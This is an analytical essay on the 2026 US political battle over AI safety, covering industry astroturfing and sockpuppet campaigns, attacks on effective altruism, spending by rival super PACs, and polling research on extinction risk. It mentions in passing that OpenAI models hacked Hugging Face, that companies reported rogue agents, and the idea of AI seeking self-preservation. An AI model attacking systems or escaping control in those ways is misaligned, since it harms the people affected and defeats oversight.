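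The campaign then turned to China, and marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2026) reproduced a sample script in which the creator has "just learned" that China might get her children's data, and declares, "I'm Team USA!!!" Safety groups pay creators too, but Plz Don't Kill Us let its fellows choose their own subjects. Build American AI's script is a fairly pure form of astroturfing, because it gave strangers a personal discovery to recite as their own.

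Around the same time, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" against the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. One of the "journalists", "Michael Chen", had emailed PauseAI in February asking for comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

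Lorenz and Johnston then linked two X accounts to the super PAC's network in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. The first, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in July 2025 and initially posted ordinary jokes. In October it switched to AI and began arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a supposed AI sceptic whose account started posting about AI the same day. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, the "Jonathan Doomer" account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

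Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that the accounts mocked critics with pictures of people with Down syndrome, and that Leading the Future's affiliates, including Vlasto, did almost all the amplification. Tech Oversight Project opposes the super PAC, and its headline goes further than the evidence. The dates and the amplification make a connection likely, but they don't establish who ordered the posts or whether anyone approved the picture of the rifle. If there was a connection, people on the industry's side were inventing violent safety advocates while blaming real ones for violence.

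### The administration turns on effective altruism

David Sacks was already using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a post in which Sacks argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. A month earlier, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, he had called Anthropic a consistent foe of the administration.

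The idea became official messaging after Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. On 14 September 2026 Trump told Jensen Huang of Nvidia that "the whole thing is a hoax". Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reported that he also compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change, and predicted that the public would soon find out whom they were working for. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its research chief, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission". By 17 September the posts were so regular that Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described effective altruists as the campaign's chosen enemy.

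The following week a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there wrote it. The adviser argued that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families". The charge about foreigners comes closest to being fair, since Peter Singer's founding argument was that distance makes no moral difference, but that means counting foreigners equally, not preferring them. The memo also dwells on abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't connect any of them to Amodei.

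Toby Ord and William MacAskill have a much better claim than Amodei to having built the effective altruism movement. Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and AFP calls him a key figure in the movement's early days, so "early supporter" would be accurate. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also called for a slower pace of AI development without becoming the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei's politics and his focus on safety made him an easy foil, and a senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so the attacks could cost it money.

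The administration acted on some of what the safety advocates wanted. In October, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models. It also assigned Michael, who had called the safety movement's ideology dangerous, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Incident reporting is one of the movement's oldest and mildest demands.

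### The critics' case

The memes draw on an argument that deserves an answer. The critics say that a few rich donors fund the researchers who find AI dangerous, the advocates who publicise the danger and some of the reporters who cover it. They also say that the rules these people want would protect large companies, above all Anthropic, from competition. They conclude that the warnings serve private interests.

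#### A small donor network

The claim about donors is largely true. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the safety movement who also attacked *The AI Doc*, has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts their combined spending on existential risk from AI at over $1 billion. Her estimate is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own AI totals for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 come to $871 million.

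The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gave much larger figures, calculating that the network had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion pledged. The *New York Post* used these figures in a story about the cost of "AI doomerism". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the story deceptive. The objection is fair because, by the *Post*'s own account, only about $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The pledged sum also matches the estimated value of the pledge by Anthropic's co-founders, who haven't promised it all to AI safety.

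The critics have little evidence that the donors direct what the groups say. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article defending Sacks, lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to groups that promoted Coxon's thread, but acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks thought. He has a point, since its members disagree about whether to halt AI or only make companies publish safety plans. But groups can avoid offending a shared donor without being told to, and this is also the strongest form of the complaint about the Tarbell Center.

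Sacks's larger claim, that this money turned Americans against AI, has much weaker support. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in censorship, economic growth and much else that affects such answers, so the gap doesn't show that donors influenced American opinion. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires stress.

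#### Rules that favour big companies

The Dossier argues that outside monitors and blanket restrictions would impose "impossibly high compliance costs" on smaller competitors, leaving Anthropic and OpenAI with a duopoly. Vice President JD Vance likewise wondered whether the companies' requests for regulation were a "Trojan horse". Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and this happens often enough for the suspicion to be reasonable.

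The main reply is that the proposed laws exempt small companies. SB 1047 and the June 2026 House draft both had high thresholds, and the FRONTIER Act's full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending, as thezvi pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2*. A start-up with $30 million in revenue would have paid nothing for the House draft's audits.

This reply doesn't answer every objection. A regulator could lower the thresholds later. Zvi Mowshowitz was exasperated to find this objection in the first analysis of the FRONTIER Act he came across, but the possibility would matter to a company deciding whether to release an open model. Rules can also hurt a challenger that grows past a threshold while it is still far behind the leaders. The critics' best point, which the exemptions don't answer, is that if every company slows down at the same time, the leaders, including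 Anthropic, stay ahead.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares METR, an outside evaluator that Amodei's allies would let inside the companies, with the fact-checkers and disinformation researchers who advised social networks. Its case against METR includes the views of METR's chief executive on open borders and a partnership with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither is relevant to whether METR can test a model properly. But if outside evaluators gain real power over when a company may release a product, the public should know who chose them, how they test, and whether the companies they test pay them.

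Big companies also stand to gain from light regulation. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. Microsoft, Meta and IBM joined the campaign against restrictions on open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that might have to comply with new laws. By the Dossier's own logic, their arguments should be as suspect as Amodei's, but it presents their side as a coalition of entrepreneurs and citizens.

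#### Warnings that serve private interests

Even if both earlier claims were entirely right, they would not show that the warnings are false. Adelstein told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

The motive is also less clear than the critics suggest. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, so both have an interest in its success. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Tallinn's fund supports, wants a halt to frontier AI development that would destroy much of Anthropic's value, and the institute's co-founder Yudkowsky was giving the same warnings long before Anthropic existed.

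When Amodei proposes a rule, readers should check whether it would help Anthropic, and when Marc Andreessen opposes one, they should check whether he would benefit from its defeat. The critics have given good reasons to be sceptical of whoever designs the rules, but no reasons to think that AI is safe.

### Who drove the backlash

Johnston studied the attacks on safety advocates in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), written for The Midas Project's publication, Model Republic. He describes using AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had been around for some time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

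Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives working for them. The accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also named Innovation Council Action, which former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich launched in March 2026 with a promise to spend $100 million. The group had a scorecard ranking lawmakers by their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*. Johnston acknowledged that commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, as did a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

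Hashim (2026) later found a closer connection to Sacks, reporting in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that a Utah filing lists three directors of Innovation Council Action, two of them executives at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Hashim's newsletter gets much of its money from AI safety funders, but the filing is public. Sacks therefore has links to three of the sources on Johnston's list: the White House, the podcast and the advocacy group. That makes the backlash look less like a broad uprising, though the links may only reflect how many roles Sacks has.

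The analysis has serious limits. Johnston picked accounts because they were attacking safety advocates, so his data can't show what share of all the criticism came from insiders. One would also expect a spike after Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay if independent critics were reading the same news. The overlap between accounts doesn't show that anyone coordinated them, just as the early reposts of Coxon's thread don't show that the safety movement staged it. Johnston himself wrote that the accusation of running an influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets", which concedes that it fits the targets to some degree.

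The Midas Project is also a party to the dispute. It campaigns for AI safety, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said at the time that the company found it suspicious that several nonprofits had opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Johnston therefore has reasons to want to find a conspiracy in the industry, just as Weiss-Blatt and Sacks have reasons to want to find one among philanthropists.

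In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* came closer to showing payment. It identified over 80 influencers on X who had "likely" received money to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". An influencer marketing company called Urban Legend appeared to have organised the campaigns. Most of the posts disclosed no sponsor, but one was labelled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI, and other campaigns shared connections with Innovation Council Action. The label is solid evidence of payment for that post but only suggestive for the rest. The articles also defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, which fits oddly with Build American AI's warnings about China winning the race.

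### What the two sides have spent

Leading the Future did not outspend every other group in the 2026 midterm elections, although it had looked likely to. Its main rival was Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and has affiliated Republican, Democratic and bipartisan super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million. By 30 June Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in total, and Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic therefore supplied a quarter of the money.

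| Date | Measure | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 and June 2026 | Money raised | Over $100 million (Leading the Future, at launch) | $80 million (Public First Action, by June) |
| June 2026 | Spent on the midterms | Over $22 million (Leading the Future) | Over $13 million (Public First) |
| 6 November 2026 | Spent by all AI-focused super PACs | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

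The June spending figures come from *Transformer*'s *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) provides the November figures, using federal filings that *Transformer* had compiled. Leading the Future hardly increased its spending after the summer. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Conway's employee Jay Carney said Conway regretted ever giving to it. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank in mid-October. Some of its late spending even went to Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill.

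The $44.4 million is a generous count of safety-side money, because Gage includes two PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, that she classes as populist and Hashim and Irwin class as safety groups. Their donors may care more about jobs and data centres than about extinction. The totals also leave out a lot of spending on both sides. Meta was backing a separate super PAC expected to spend about $65 million, mostly on state races. By June there was no record of Innovation Council Action spending any of its promised $100 million, but a nonprofit like it can pay for much besides election advertising without reporting it until later. On the safety side, Coefficient Giving's grants are far larger than all the election money, though most of them pay for research. The totals also don't capture the influence of a president's posts.

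Neither side is very open about its donors. Build American AI and Innovation Council Action can hide theirs, and so can Public First Action. When Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, the group had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. This should embarrass a group whose central demand is transparency from AI companies.

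### How effective altruists responded

Coefficient Giving, the movement's best-known funder, had been strengthening its public relations before the attacks began. It hired editors from *Time* and Vox, and in November 2025 it dropped the name Open Philanthropy. Sacks complained about its "propaganda money" that same month, but the new name was probably not a reply to him, since organisations take months to choose one. The change did not deter critics, and the Bull Moose Project placed "Coefficient Giving" at the centre of the donor network it described.

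At first the foundation answered Sacks by stressing its enthusiasm for technology. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science" as well as unprecedented risks, and that the foundation's work was nonpartisan. Anthropic has distanced itself from the movement. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles for Anthropic's models, called it "not a theme of the organization". Many of the company's early employees and investors had ties to the movement, so this was unlikely to satisfy the White House.

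After the *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", the Centre for Effective Altruism chose to speak publicly more often. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that he saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because "people are curious to learn about us now". He accepted some of the blame, saying that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that the movement could explain them better. He also pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October as a sign of recovery from the Bankman-Fried scandal.

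Nobody runs effective altruism, which makes it harder to improve how it is explained. Robinson's centre supports the movement but doesn't direct it, so he can't promise that a local group or a blogger will stick to his account. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good to have no leader or official spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Amodei has distanced himself from effective altruism, but Trump's allies have cast him as its leader.

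## What changes public opinion about AI risk

When David Sacks says that donors' money turned Americans against AI, he assumes that the messages this money pays for can change people's minds. Researchers have begun to test this, but there are few randomised experiments on AI risk. Most of the other evidence comes from before-and-after surveys, focus groups and polls, which are weaker forms of evidence.

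### What a few headlines do

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three online studies conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American and the rest British. Some people read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as biased decisions, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the writing was similar across groups.

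The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 0.28 points higher than in the control group in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the rise was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. This rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, corrected for testing many at once.

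A shift of 0.28 points would result if, out of every 100 people who read the headlines, 28 chose the next answer up and the other 72 answered as they would have anyway. If some people moved up two steps, fewer than 28 would have changed their answer, and if some moved down, more would have.

Newspapers usually report the share of people above some cutoff, such as everyone who answered 4 or 5. A five-point scale has four such cutoffs, so the 28 upward steps per 100 people move an average of seven people across each one. If 35 people in 100 would have answered 4 or 5 without the headlines, about 42 would after reading them. That is a decent effect for five headlines, but it is far too small to turn a country against a technology unless the effects add up over many headlines.

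Hoes and Gilardi questioned participants right after they read the headlines. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether participants would support or sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article focuses on the ratings, which required no commitment.

### Longer texts and a live talk

Reading longer texts about AI may change more of people's opinions than reading headlines alone. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI, with the human terms either left in or edited out, and found little or no difference in how readers' opinions changed. To check that one reading session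 could change opinions at all, they had another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks.

After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor for the change in views of AI's effect on society was about 147,000 to 1, which makes a real change nearly certain but doesn't mean it was large.

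The result for safety testing is less reliable. Its factor was 37 to 1, but people answered different questions before and after reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions invited gloomier answers, the result would look like persuasion even if the article had persuaded no one. The four groups who read neutral articles answered the same two sets and would have made a good comparison, but the analysis compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The evidence of a change in opinion was inconclusive on the question closest to the safety movement's concerns, whether humans might lose control of AI.

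In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. They asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

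Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This fits the common-sense idea that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it, but the groups were very small. The audience was also unusual. The typical attendee arrived thinking the chance was about even, while the typical AI researcher in a large 2023 survey said 5%. Half of the roughly 180 people present didn't complete both surveys, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results.

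Experts who hadn't chosen to attend a talk on extinction would be a harder audience. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 such experts rate nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, another was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that doesn't mention extinction, was the baseline. Each text had about 28 readers, far too few to detect a difference as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

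In the opening questions of Field's survey, about 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation, and much of the argument for extinction risk depends on it. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the concepts should come first, but the lack of worry could instead explain the unfamiliarity, because people tend not to read about a worry they find silly. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

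### Which messages and which messengers

Open letters make news because famous people sign them, but famous signatures may not persuade readers. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts showed about 500 Americans ten arguments that AI is dangerous, and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimate of the danger. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best. When the survey also included a counterargument, people became less worried instead, according to a comment on the AI Impacts blog. That matters because campaigners rarely get to speak without an opponent replying. Still, AI Impacts called the survey casual.

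Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave a similar result on messengers, at least for conservatives. The message-testing firm Engagious ran "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In late July its script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the August sessions the details of OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both groups.

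Engagious doesn't publish the number of participants or the dial scores, and adding the attack wasn't the only change to the script. The August version also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction and dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users hadn't believed about themselves. The finding is still believable, because people accept an example of something that happened more easily than a prediction. If it is right, OpenAI's security failure helped the campaigners' case among conservatives more than the most famous signatures they could collect.

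Participants in July supported all six policies Engagious tested, such as requiring companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific rules. Campaigners who only want incident reporting may therefore not need to persuade anyone about extinction, but those who want a worldwide halt probably do.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, advises against leading with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, children second and existential risk last.

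Trippenbach and colleagues blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of the danger. Those explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them. It ranked messages against each other and didn't measure how persuasive each one was on its own. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore do little to get people to act. The survey took place in October 2025, nine months before the Hugging Face attack gave communicators a real event to cite in messages about extinction.

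### How long the effect lasts

None of these studies included a follow-up survey weeks later. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over time might have effects that a single session can't show. The only longer-term measure is a poll question that pollsters repeat.

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and about 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The extinction statement made headlines around the world that May, but when YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, the share was 43%. The fall is small enough to be partly chance, but the polls show no lasting rise from a year of unusually heavy coverage. YouGov (2025) later reported that concern had increased since March of that year. Chatbots were spreading through offices and schools at the time, so the increase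 isn't good evidence that any campaign changed opinion.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of the safety movement often say that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the case under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which the rejoinder *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Applied to individual members of the public, the argument goes roughly like this:

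1. Reading about extinction makes people worry more about extinction.
2. People have only so much worry to spend on AI, so more worry about extinction means less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
3. People who worry less about those harms press less hard for anyone to fix them.
4. So talk of extinction weakens the pressure to fix present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support step 1 but give little support to step 2. In their first study, extinction headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third study, a larger attempt to replicate the first two, found a small rise in that rating instead, which was probably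 chance. In every condition of the third study, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely.

This is good evidence against a large distraction effect, but step 3 remains untested. The method makes distraction hard to find because people rated each danger separately and could give every danger a high score, whereas they have to choose when deciding which of two petitions to sign or which article to finish.

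The critics' more serious argument is about institutions. Money and legislative time are limited, and a senator who spends a hearing on rogue AI agents can't spend it on deepfakes. A survey of individuals can't test this argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set it out formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

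Swoboda and colleagues think there is little support for most of the argument that warnings of AI catastrophe help AI companies and distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but the release of ChatGPT explains that rise better than worry about AI does, and it explains the worry too. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing risks down. Policymakers have also continued to address present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

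One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, as the paper states. Their examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but not how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Answering that would require counting hearings, bills and grants on each subject before and after 2023, and comparing the results with those from a similar country or legislature where extinction got less attention. It would also require knowing whether donors like Dustin Moskovitz would otherwise have funded work on bias, which seems unlikely.

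The critics' best recent example may be the House draft of June 2026, which combined audits meant to prevent catastrophe with a three-year freeze on some state AI laws. If Congress ever trades existing protections for safety rules in this way, the distraction will have happened in a negotiation, regardless of what the public was worrying about. But the industry has its own reasons for wanting the freeze, and was asking for one long before it had to offer audits in return.

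### How the question changes the answer

Poll results on extinction vary so much that campaigners and their opponents can usually find one that suits them. In 2023, 46% told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only about 17% chose AI in another YouGov poll that year, which let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which repeated that question, nuclear war led with 55%, ahead of climate change with 34%. The word "concerned" probably accounts for much of the gap between the 2023 results. People can be concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely because it would be so terrible, whereas choosing from a list forces them to compare causes.

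Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in The Argument, reported that about a quarter of voters in mid-2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. More than twice that share agreed that AI "could" threaten humanity's survival when Data for Progress asked voters in three states, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). People can agree that something "could" happen even if they think it very unlikely.

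Two other polls suggest that people hold these views loosely. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is lower than the 2023 figure for AI alone, even though the broader category includes both AI and nuclear weapons. In October 2025 most Americans in a Yahoo and YouGov poll said that AI would probably destroy humanity one day, while 61% said that it would probably never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). The two beliefs are compatible, because a less intelligent machine could still destroy humanity with the wrong weapons, but it seems unlikely that many people had reasoned this way.

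| What pollsters asked | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46% |
| The same question | YouGov, November 2023 | 43% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival | Data for Progress, Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, 2026 | 60–65% |
| Very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | David Shor, September 2026 | 64% |
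| AI is one of my two most important issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |

Even identical wording can produce different results. In 2023 the think tank Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. A poll of voters that July found 70% agreement with the same wording, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates found about 40%. The two 2023 results may differ simply because one sample covered adults and the other voters. The Harvard result suggests that educated people close to the subject aren't necessarily alarmed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also from Rethink Priorities, found that people who disagreed mostly said other problems mattered more.

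### Support for slowing down

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI in repeated polls. Quinnipiac (2026) found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Before the midterms, 64% of voters in 37 swing districts were more concerned than excited about AI, and 63% opposed building a data centre in their community, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*.

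Nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development in a national poll that circulated on X in September 2026, a claim thezvi repeated. That figure combines people who want a little more caution with people who want everything halted, so it doesn't show majority support for what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. Shor, a Democratic pollster, also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even when the question mentioned the risk from China. This result is more impressive because competition with China is opponents' main argument.

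### High agreement, low priority

Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. A lawmaker who ignores that 2% risks few votes, partly because some of them would never switch parties. A lawmaker who takes on the industry may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising, as Alex Bores did. Trippenbach and colleagues argue more generally that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens. Broad public agreement then makes a position safe for politicians to take in speeches but gives them little reason to fight for a bill.

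By September 2026, AI was quickly becoming more important to voters. Shor tracks how much voters care about 39 issues, and concern about AI grew more than concern about any other in the year to March, according to Rosa Del Mar (2026), a weak source because the website's summaries are machine-written. Shor then announced that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. When asked, he said this put AI 22nd of the 39 issues, about level with crime.

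Mowshowitz's newsletter gives no date for Shor's post. Mowshowitz was writing on 1 October, the day after the Senate hearing on rogue agents, and discussed the post as part of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September, so the week of the jump almost certainly fell between those dates. It could be the week of the resignation and Amodei's essay, or equally a later one, when the White House was attacking effective altruists and companies were reporting more rogue agents. The jump is good evidence that September's events as a whole made voters care more about AI, but poor evidence for the effect of one post.

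It is less clear how much this changed lawmakers' incentives. Mowshowitz, who would like it to be a turning point, thought salience was still low and doubted the full shift in opinion would remain after adjusting for that. The exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice suggests a bigger change, though it is easier to call an issue important than to rank it above the cost of living. In the three states Data for Progress polled, about three quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI companies' super PACs. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for regulation, co-ran that poll, and people often overstate how much donations affect their vote. But if even some of them meant it, the industry's money has become less of a threat to its critics.

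Lawmakers can respond to this pressure without regulating how companies train their most powerful models. The voters who now rank AI as an important issue worry about extinction, but they probably worry more about jobs, electricity bills and their children. A member of Congress can respond to many of them by opposing a data centre or restricting chatbots for teenagers.
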